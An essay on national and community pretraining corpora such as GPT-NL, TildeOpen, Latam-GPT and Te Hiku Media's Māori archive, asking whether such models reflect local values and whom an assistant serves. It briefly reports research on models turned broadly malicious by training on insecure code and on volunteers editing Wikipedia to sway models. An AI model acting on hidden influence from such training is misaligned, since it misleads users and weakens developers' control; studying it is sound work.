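Most pretraining corpora represent whoever wrote a lot of text that developers could collect. Some projects instead start with a group of people, such as Dutch speakers or Māori, and then look for text to match. Their developers still have to decide whose text counts and whose permission they need, and small groups may not have enough text for a large model. There is little evidence so far that the resulting models reflect the group's values, even when they write its language well.

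### A Dutch corpus from public records

The Dutch economics ministry funds GPT-NL, a model that the research organisation TNO is developing with two public partners. According to *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, the team wanted permission for everything it used, either directly from the copyright holder or through a licence that allows commercial use. This ruled out Wikipedia, because its licence requires adaptations to be shared on the same terms and the law is unclear on whether a language model counts as an adaptation. The rule also excluded almost all of the web. The developers found about 2.8 billion tokens of Dutch web text with a Creative Commons licence, but kept only about 40 million after strict filtering and checking the largest sites by hand.

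Most of the remaining text comes from public institutions. The table groups the public corpus's 36.4 billion Dutch tokens by source.

| Source of the Dutch text | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, parliaments, courts and EU bodies | 23.9 billion | 66% |
| YouTube transcripts translated into Dutch | 6.2 billion | 17% |
| Archives and the national library | 4.1 billion | 11% |
| Sentences generated from Wikidata, a database of facts | 1.3 billion | 4% |
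| Other, such as company bylaws and school materials | 0.9 billion | 2% |

Municipal council documents make up 39% of the corpus. The team did not remove duplicates across collections, so some official documents may count more than once. The archival works are at least 100 years old. A living Dutch person is therefore much more likely to appear in this corpus as a councillor or judge than as a member of the public commenting on the council online.

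The model itself learns from a wider range of people, because the team added about 25 billion Dutch tokens under private agreements with news publishers and other partners. If every token counted once, official text would fall from 66% to 39% of the Dutch total.

But the developers repeat some collections more than others. They rate each collection's risk of harming the model's output, considering offensive language, personal information and poor quality, and generally repeat the riskier ones less. Most developers instead use benchmark scores to justify such weights. These developers also check samples by hand so that their filters don't discard dialects for being "less Dutch". They kept archives with a lot of harmful material because these also hold much of the context of Dutch culture and history.

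### Equal weight for languages

Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, aimed instead to give smaller languages more weight in its 34-language model. *TildeOpen LLM* points out that even EuroLLM, a model meant for Europe, was trained about half on English and only 9% on Europe's smaller languages. Tilde's developers repeated text in small languages up to 2.5 times. They gave each language a roughly equal share of the first 7.5% and the last 25% of training, and in between they kept the shares closer to the amounts of text available.

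English still accounts for about 20% of Tilde's tokens after repetition, and Latvian for about 1%. Per speaker, however, Latvian has far more. It has fewer than 2 million speakers and more than 11,000 tokens for each of them, while English has about 265 for each of its 1.5 billion. Giving languages equal weight does not give their speakers equal weight, just as giving every American state two senators does not give every American an equal vote.

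Tilde's developers also removed Russian state propaganda. They began with lists of banned websites, including lists from Latvia's media regulator, but anti-Ukrainian and strongly anti-Western text remained. They then used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5% of Russian documents.

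Sorting by topic doesn't separate texts by their authors' positions. It would remove a Russian exile's essay against the war along with articles in favour of it, and a gay Russian's memoir along with attacks on gay people. The filter probably reduces the Russian government's influence, but it may also remove what some of the government's critics wrote on the subjects they care about most.

Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre built the Swiss model Apertus. They used web text without asking each author for permission, but removed sites that had opted out of AI crawling. They applied these opt-outs to old crawls too, so if a newspaper opted out in 2025, they also removed its pages from earlier years.

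The people who wrote the text in Apertus's corpus are not especially Swiss. The corpus covers more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of it is in languages other than English. The developers introduced Swiss values more directly in post-training, using a charter that draws on Swiss constitutional principles such as neutrality and consensus to guide answers to controversial questions. "National model" can therefore mean that a country's institutions built the model, that its people wrote the text or that its values guided the post-training, and a model that meets one of these descriptions doesn't always meet the others.

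### Regional text on a foreign model

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates Latam-GPT, which adapts Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to Latin America. The team continued pretraining the model on regional text, then fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* lists court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia among the sources. The text covers 20 countries, and more than 75 institutions helped gather it, according to a copy of the model card from LatamGPT.

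The regional corpus has about 297 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, so the regional text is about 2% of the model's total training data. Its influence is greater than that share suggests, because models tend to retain recent material better. Still, the model first learned about the world, including Latin America, from authors Meta chose.

Singapore's SEA-LION project has moved towards this approach. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, with about 13% of the text in Southeast Asian languages. Later versions adapt models from Meta, Google or the Chinese company Alibaba. Adapting a model is far cheaper than training one from scratch and usually produces a more capable one. But a project to represent Southeast Asia now starts from models trained on text that American or Chinese companies selected.

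### State-directed corpora in China

The Chinese government influences what developers may use as training text. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies that offer public chatbots should check samples from each data source and reject a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The list of such content starts with violations of "core socialist values", which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the country's image.

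The Chinese state also supplies text. In December 2023, the Cyber Security Association of China, which works under the country's internet regulator, released about 120 gigabytes of Chinese web text for training models. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that a research institute under the same regulator had built a chatbot partly on Xi Jinping's political philosophy. These measures add to the government-scripted news already common in Chinese text about politics.

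Official judgments affect corpora outside China too, since Tilde's list of banned sites came partly from a state body. But Tilde chose to apply the list to its training data, and another European developer could choose not to. A Chinese company needs the regulator's approval to launch a public chatbot, so in practice it has much less choice. A corpus built under China's rules represents the nation as its government wants people to see it, and citizens who disagree have no obvious way to be included.

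### Guardianship of Māori recordings

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster and technology organisation that belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand. Over more than 30 years, it has built up about 1,000 hours of recorded speech in te reo Māori, the Māori language. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku Media's models use only material that people contributed with full consent.

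In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), Te Hiku Media describes itself as the recordings' kaitiaki, or guardian, and not their owner. Under its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence, it doesn't release the data openly and decides requests for access according to tikanga, or Māori custom. The licence requires any use to respect the people the data came from and any benefit to flow back to them.

The licence also prohibits some uses altogether, which Mahelona (2022) lists in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* as surveillance, discrimination and persecution. The terms for one of Te Hiku Media's language tools require a signed agreement and forbid customers from using the tool to build their own Māori corpora (Kukutai, 2024). Under the software versions of Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License*, people who use its pronunciation app choose whether to share their recordings, and Te Hiku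 Media becomes the guardian of any they share. Another organisation that sends in its own recordings for processing remains their guardian.

GPT-NL's developers also sought permission, but from copyright holders, and then published the corpus for anyone to use. Te Hiku Media rejects this kind of openness because large technology companies have the money and computers to benefit from it, and most Indigenous people do not. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, distinguishes Māori data sovereignty, which means that Māori govern the data, from the usual sense of "data sovereignty", which means that data falls under the laws of the country where it is stored. Keeping the recordings on a server in Auckland would therefore not be enough to establish Māori data sovereignty.

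Community control still leaves the question of who speaks for the community. Mahelona advises that Indigenous people lead such projects, or at least make up more than half of the leadership, and that they receive the funding and pass it on to other partners. He also tells them to ask whether they are in a position to make decisions that affect everyone in the group. In 2013, a meeting of elders and other native speakers approved Te Hiku Media's move into digital technology. Its archive favours highly proficient speakers, which makes sense for saving a language. But many Māori today mainly speak English, so the recordings are a selective sample of Māori opinion.

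A licence doesn't cover recordings that other people collect elsewhere. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the training data for Whisper, its speech recognition system, included 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the internet, more than Te Hiku Media's whole archive. Some of that audio may be English, since OpenAI found that its software had mislabelled a lot of English audio as Welsh. If a community refuses to share its best recordings, companies may still build tools for its language from worse ones, without its consent or any benefit to it.

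### Volunteers who choose the sources

Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, started with so few texts that it could not be selective. For many of these languages, the largest collection of translated text came from the Jehovah's Witnesses. In 2020, Wilhelmina Nekoto and colleagues described how participants added their own material. One held sessions with Damara speakers in Namibia to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. Others translated their own writing into Yoruba, including religious stories and undergraduate theses.

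BigScience, an international research workshop with more than 1,000 participants, tried something similar on a much larger scale. Its ROOTS corpus, which Hugo Laurençon and colleagues described in 2022, covers 46 human languages and was used to train a model called BLOOM. Participants chose and documented the sources for 62% of the text. The other 38% came from a web crawl, and fluent speakers helped set the filters for each language.

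The organisers started with some of the world's most widely spoken languages. Any group of three or more fluent participants could then add another if they agreed to select sources and guide the processing. ROOTS therefore includes Basque and Catalan but neither German nor Japanese. This was a fair way to divide voluntary work, but it gave the most influence to people with the time and contacts to join an international AI project. Involving speakers of a language also did little to increase the amount of text available in it. English made up about 30% of the corpus, while 20 languages from sub-Saharan Africa together made up well under 0.1%.

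### Too little text, or text from elsewhere

These projects differ enormously in size.

| Project | Text |
|---|---|
| Apertus | 15 trillion tokens |
| TildeOpen | 2 trillion tokens, including repeats |
| ROOTS | about 350 billion tokens |
| Latam-GPT | about 297 billion tokens, added to Llama 3.1 |
| GPT-NL, public Dutch text | 36 billion tokens |
| Te Hiku Media | about 1,000 hours of speech |

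At 150 words a minute, 1,000 hours of speech comes to about 9 million words. The small models of nineteenth-century Polish were trained on more than 300 times as many. Te Hiku Media's archive helped it build transcription software and a synthetic voice, but it is far too small to pretrain a capable chatbot.

Repeating text helps only up to a point. Tilde found about 10 million tokens of Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia. Even when repeated more than twice, they made up only about 0.001% of the total. Repetition also can't add opinions that no Latgalian author wrote down.

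Translation can enlarge a corpus, but the added text comes from people outside the community it is meant to represent. GPT-NL's YouTube transcripts were machine-translated into Dutch from English and Spanish. The developers included them partly because they come from such a variety of authors. They probably make the corpus less official in tone, but the jokes, complaints and opinions in them mostly come from people outside the Netherlands. Masakhane faced the same problem. In 2022, David Adelani and colleagues showed that a few thousand good translations per language could greatly improve translation software, but many of the news articles in their dataset were originally in English or French.

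Synthetic text can bring the writing of a foreign model, as well as foreign authors, into a national corpus. GPT-NL's team turned facts from Wikidata into simple Dutch sentences, then had Microsoft's Phi-4 reword them. The team limited the risk by letting the model rephrase facts from known sources but not write from scratch. Projects with less text may find such a strict rule hard to follow.

Asking for permission also affects who ends up in a corpus. A project that needs billions of tokens can negotiate with a ministry, court system or publisher that can approve a huge collection at once, but not realistically with a million forum users. GPT-NL relies on official records partly because of its high standard of consent, and Latam-GPT's use of courts, libraries and textbooks has a similar effect. Web crawls include more ordinary people, but only those who post online, and without asking them.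 Te Hiku Media recorded ordinary speakers with their consent, but this took 30 years and produced a small corpus.

### Do regional models express regional values?

Projects usually test their models on language and knowledge. Tilde's human evaluators found that TildeOpen made up to ten times fewer errors per 100 words than Google's Gemma 2 in smaller languages. This benefits Latvians and Estonians, but a grammatically perfect sentence can express anyone's values. Some knowledge tests are poor measures of local relevance. Tilde's developers note that two of the standard tests they used are translations that keep their American cultural context, so they added a set of national exams in the original languages.

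The team behind Latam-GPT released the model's weights on 1 June 2026 without any benchmark results, so a language-model researcher who writes as vgaraujov tested it independently in *Local Knowledge at a Price*. The comparison included Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, which shares Latam-GPT's base model, so it gives a fairly direct measure of what the regional training and fine-tuning added. But the regional tests measure knowledge of Latin America, and a model could do well on them while still answering a question about family duties as a Californian would.

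Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested values more directly in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* They collected value questionnaires from 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for a dataset called Re3Culture. Many also answered questions about concrete situations, such as conflicts at work or in the family. The researchers recruited people with long experience of the culture and aimed for a mix of ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups.

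They then put similar questions to models, including five from the region: Japan's LLM-jp and Swallow, South Korea's EXAONE and A.X, and SEA-LION. They measured how far each model's values were from the average of everyone they had surveyed in that culture. Both regional and general models usually came closer to that average on the main questionnaire when asked to play a member of the culture. But a substantial gap remained, and random samples of the human participants came much closer to the full group than the models did.

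The human samples had an advantage because the researchers drew them from the group they were trying to match. A sample containing 80% of the participants could hardly be far from the average of all of them. The researchers also analysed the models' default answers in English, using local languages only when the models played a role, so a Japanese model's default answers in Japanese might be closer to Japanese people's. But neither objection explains why the models' answers also varied less between demographic groups than people's did. The models' simulations were generally closer to adults under 45 than to older people. In Singapore, they were closer to the Chinese, Indian and Malay communities than to smaller groups such as Eurasians.

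The simulations were also closer to what people believed their community valued than to what they valued themselves. Yao and colleagues suggest that models reproduce widely visible ideas about a culture more easily than its members' actual priorities. If so, adding more local newspapers and official documents might not help much, since these show a society's expectations far better than people's private views.

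The study also included versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B that the researchers had fine-tuned for individual countries. They trained some of these on surveys, treating each country's most common answer as correct. If 55% of a country's respondents chose one answer and 45% chose another, the model learned only the first, so the training discarded the disagreement that the survey recorded.

Even a model that matched a country's questionnaire answers might not match its people's decisions. Yao and colleagues used each participant's questionnaire answers to predict which of two values that person would put first in a specific situation. The predictions were right only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

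An earlier study of India, *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), is even less encouraging. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues compared six Indian models with six global ones, using nationally representative surveys and questions about everyday practices. The Indian models were no closer to Indian norms than the global ones, and the average American's answers were closer to Indians' values than any Indian model's were. The researchers attribute this mainly to a lack of text with local cultural content, especially in pretraining.

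Some evidence, however, suggests that the choice of text can help. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarises a 2024 study that simulated surveys in Arabic and English. The models' answers were closer to people's when the questions were in the culture's main language and the model had suitable pretraining. Later studies of other languages, though, found that changing the language alone was unreliable.

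No published study seems to have isolated whether models trained from scratch express local values better than adapted ones. The Re3Culture study includes a possible comparison from Japan, between LLM-jp, which is trained from scratch, and a version of Swallow adapted from OpenAI's gpt-oss. However, the two also differ in size and post-training, so even a clear difference between them would not show that the corpus was responsible. A better test would train both kinds of model on the same local text, give them the same post-training and compare them with the same survey respondents.

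### The argument over national representation

Supporters of these projects say that outsiders misrepresent their countries. Chile's science minister, Aldo Valle, told AFP that Latam-GPT would combat "prejudices" and stop models from always depicting Latin America in the same way (*Latam-GPT*, 2026). Murray-Rust and colleagues offer a more philosophical defence, though they aren't writing about national models in particular. They argue that every language model's output reflects some position, so it is a mistake to treat one model as neutral and others as biased. On this view, a corpus of Dutch council minutes is no more partial than a corpus of pages that Reddit users liked, and its developers are more open about whose text it contains.

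But Murray-Rust and colleagues also say that a model's position builds up in layers, from the corpus through tuning and system prompts to the conversation. A national corpus changes only the first layer. If developers then fine-tune the model on answers from American assistants, the model could lose many of its local features, especially its range of opinion.

Critics can also object that nations are too diverse to represent with one model. In the Re3Culture questionnaires, demographic groups within a culture differed by an average of 0.31 points on a six-point scale, almost as much as the 0.35 between cultures. The 0.31 may be too high, because averages for small groups are noisy. But it fits the common experience that a young woman in Seoul may have more in common with one in Tokyo than with her own grandfather. A corpus that represents "Koreans" has to include both her and her grandfather,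 and the national label doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

Defenders can point to the same data. Yao and colleagues found that participants from another culture represented a culture less well than even a small random sample of its own people. Nationality therefore carries information about people's values, although it leaves out a great deal. This supports including local people, but it doesn't show that a government or a national research institute is the best body to choose them.

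For some communities, controlling their data matters more than having a model match their average values. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) reports a speech in which the head of Te Hiku Media argued that Indigenous people who lose control of their data will lose their language and identity. By that standard, a transcription tool that Māori govern and benefit from is a success, even if it is never used to answer questions about values.

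## Does the authorship of a corpus matter for whom a model should serve?

A model could get most of its opinions from millions of authors and still have good reason to work for just one person. Where its values came from therefore doesn't settle whom it should serve, and people who agree on the evidence hold quite different positions on this.

A single case makes the positions easier to compare. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her mother is 82, lives alone and has fallen twice this year, and asks what she should do. She doesn't say whether she thinks children should take their parents in, how much of her career she would give up, or what her mother wants. The chatbot might begin with fall alarms and home help, with having her mother move in with her, or with how to choose a care home, and each of these starting points favours some values over others.

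### Serving the person who asks

Many alignment researchers would say that the assistant should serve the daughter, no matter who wrote its corpus. On this view, the corpus supplies knowledge and skill, and post-training determines what the model does with them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) states the premise that pretraining gives a model impressive capacities but doesn't by itself align it with human goals. A doctor also learns from thousands of textbook authors, but she works for her patients. Defenders can add that one-sided preference data turned a mostly neutral model into a firm supporter or opponent of abortion. If developers have that much control over a model's values, they can reasonably be expected to aim at the user's interests.

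Coyne's paper is about raters, but its reasoning can also test whether authors have a competing claim. Raters might extend the developers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or have the authority to decide how a model behaves. Most authors have never heard of the developers, so they can't be extending the developers' judgments. Their text certainly provides evidence. But Coyne argues that raters have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and that the developers probably also have to consent to being bound by them. People whose writing ends up in a web crawl meet neither condition. By this reasoning, developers have no duty to obey those people, though they have good reason to learn from them.

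For the daughter, this suggests an assistant that asks what she wants and then helps her achieve it. That is sensible, but she may have asked because she doesn't know what she wants, and the assistant's questions will influence what she considers. Serving one principal is a clear aim, but it leaves out other people with a stake, such as her mother. Conitzer and colleagues say that developers should ideally consider the preferences of everyone a system will affect. By that standard, the mother's wishes count even if she has never used a chatbot or written anything online.

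### What the principal leaves unsaid

Others doubt that post-training can set the target so completely. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argues that developers left the assistant character badly underspecified, and that models filled it in partly from what people had written about language models. Marks and colleagues describe a similar case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Its developers probably did not want it to claim a human body, but nearly everyone who had written about sugar cravings was human.

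What a model learns from its corpus also affects what it learns in post-training. Marks and colleagues report that training on insecure code does not make a model broadly malicious if the prompts explicitly ask for such code. The code is essentially the same, but writing it on request suggests helpfulness rather than malice. The model learned such associations from the corpus, so the effect of a developer's own training examples depends on text that other people wrote.

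Suppose a developer trains the assistant to be "caring". A caring person might urge the daughter to take her mother in, or might defend her mother's independence. The model's preference could depend on how the people who wrote its pretraining corpus described care. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built from Llama favoured words about individual goals, while those built from Gemma favoured words about relationships, even when trained on the same preference data. Two companies with the same raters might therefore produce assistants that tend to give the daughter different advice. This is speculative, since the study mostly tested single words and nobody seems to have tested advice about parents.

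This is a good argument against treating the corpus as a neutral store of knowledge. But it explains where a model's defaults come from without showing that the authors deserve to have their values served. A developer who leaves an inherited default in place is still responsible for it.

Murray-Rust and colleagues want companies to state the perspective their models reflect, so that others can challenge it. They contrast this with Neuman's more hopeful argument that models offer a moral "view from everywhere" because they represent many social identities without belonging to any. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that each model's view still comes from a "somewhere that has forgotten its address". The reply is convincing, given how unevenly the world's people contribute to training data.

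### A new kind of library or market

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think it is a mistake to treat models as agents. They compare models to print, markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises what many buyers and sellers know but leaves out most of the detail. A language model similarly summarises and reorganises what people have written.

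In their example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and millions of other letter writers, as well as the people who rated the model's answers. The daughter is likewise consulting nurses, charities, exhausted carers on forums and companies that run care homes. The chatbot blends these sources into one answer, so she can't tell whose advice she is getting.

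Such summaries can be useful and still unfair. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, gives the example of grain markets in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into broad grades so that people could buy it without inspecting every load. Grain elevator owners then mixed poorer grain with just enough good grain to earn a higher grade. The farmers who had sold them the grain felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical.

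Farrell and Shalizi also note that models tend to do worse for people with little text in the corpus. If few families like the daughter's have written about care, the advice may suit her badly, even if the developer wants only to serve her. They also argue that optimisation provides no objective way to weigh goals that have no common measure, such as the mother's safety, her independence and her daughter's career, so a person still has to choose.

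On this view, authorship matters because models create relationships between authors and users, on terms set mostly by the companies between them. Farrell and colleagues look to institutions for a remedy, much as libel law and peer review developed to control the effects of print. This approach helps with questions of power but gives the assistant little guidance on what to tell the daughter. The comparison with libraries and markets also fits a model that summarises advice better than one that books a care-home visit or pays a deposit. When a system acts for someone, its developer has to decide whose instructions it follows.

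### Credit, payment and a say

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, argues for what he calls "data dignity". In USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, he describes AI as a way for the people who made the data to collaborate. He grants that this view is technically equivalent to thinking of AI as a new kind of creature, but says it makes clearer that people are responsible for what AI does. According to UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), he also proposes explaining a model's output by calculating how much each input influenced it. In *Jaron Lanier's "Oy, AI"*, Walters (2025) quotes him asking why people can't become "proud, recognized, and wealthy" by providing better examples for AI.

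Tracing influence could help users as well as authors. The daughter might trust a recommendation less if she knew it came mostly from the websites of care-home companies.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, make an economic case for paying authors. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero and people lose the incentive to produce it. A single writer has little bargaining power because a company hardly needs any one person's text. Vincent and colleagues therefore want writers, researchers and communities to bargain jointly, through organisations they trust, over payment, reporting and limits on how companies use their data. They draw on research on "data leverage", the power people can gain over technology companies by acting together to control their data.

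Being owed payment for text in a corpus doesn't entitle a writer to influence the model's values. Bricklayers deserve wages for building a courthouse, but building it gives them no say in its verdicts. Limits on use, such as those in Te Hiku Media's licence, come closer to that kind of influence, though a community can forbid surveillance without deciding how a model should answer questions about family duty. A claim to influence needs a basis other than authorship, such as being affected by the model, and people who have never written anything can be affected too.

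If people's influence over a model depended on how much they contributed to its corpus, pretraining's accidental weighting by volume would become a right to more influence. In the earlier example with two groups, 50 prolific authors outweighed 1,000 others. It might be fair to pay those 50 more per person, but it would be hard to justify giving them more say over everyone's assistant.

Unions have so far won more on credit and pay than on training. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement stops AI-generated text from reducing a writer's credit or pay, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). But the agreement leaves open whether studios may train models on writers' work, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

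Some authors deliberately try to influence models. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied 125 Wikipedia edits by volunteers who add sourced information about animal welfare. They trained a small Llama model on 118 passages from these edits and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. In all five runs, the ten passages that most influenced the model's predictions about animal welfare came from the volunteers. On other questions about the same organisations and people, four to six of the top ten came from the volunteers, about what chance would produce.

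Brazilek and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the volunteers' group, conclude that small campaigns can influence language models, but their evidence is weaker than that suggests. The edits made up half of the passages in their training set but would be a tiny fraction of a real corpus, and the other passages weren't about animal welfare. The result mostly shows that training on text about a subject affects a model's predictions about that subject. The study also didn't test what a chatbot tells users. If such campaigns do work, they give influence to whoever is best organised instead of giving everyone a fair say.

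### Would a representative corpus be better?

A natural response to a skewed corpus is to make it more representative. Zhou and colleagues looked for a possible drawback of doing so by comparing five models' survey answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of three language models classified it as one. The table's first column of figures is a rank correlation, which is higher if a model's answers are closer to those of people in Western countries than to those of people elsewhere.

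| Model | Lean towards Western countries | Answers violating the Universal Declaration | Answers violating the African charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that as models represent more cultures, they become more likely to reproduce discriminatory beliefs. The multilingual BLOOM agreed that a man who can't father children is not a real man, but so did Llama-3, which leans much more towards Western countries. GPT-3.5 has the strongest Western lean, yet it violates the Universal Declaration at almost the same rate as Qwen. Across the five models, the correlation between Western lean and these violations is about −0.59, which is far from statistically significant with so few models.

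The judging is also imperfect. It agreed with human labels on 91% of a sample, so errors could account for differences of a few percentage points. The three judges, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, were also among the models tested. One answer counted as a violation said that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in a country's elections, which is a factual claim and may be true. The models also differ in their post-training, so the study can't show that a more diverse corpus causes violations.

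In the survey data that Zhou and colleagues used, 91% of New Zealanders said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. A model that mirrored humanity's views would sometimes defend wife-beating. Mirroring is the right standard when a user asks what people in Tajikistan think, but a bad one for the model's own advice.

Accuracy is a better standard for much of what the daughter needs to know, such as which changes to a house prevent falls and what home care costs. On these questions, agreement among many authors can be useful evidence if they tend to be right and haven't all copied the same source. But she can't work out from facts about falls how much of her career to give up.

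For that part of the answer, developers need values they can justify to the people affected, including those who disagree. Human rights provide a minimum. For example, if the mother understands the risks, her daughter shouldn't force her to move. Living together, paid help at home and a care home can all be reasonable choices within that limit, so the assistant has no good reason to present one as the obvious answer.

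Developers may mistake the habits of their own culture for justified values. A broader corpus can help prevent this because it contains the reasons that families in Lagos or Seoul give for living as they do. This is a much stronger argument for representation than giving every author a vote. Zhou and colleagues suggest writing human-rights principles into post-training, though they expect this to resolve the tension only partly. Such principles would let a developer include text by people who think daughters must always take their parents in, and have the model use it to explain that view to a daughter without telling her that she has to follow it.
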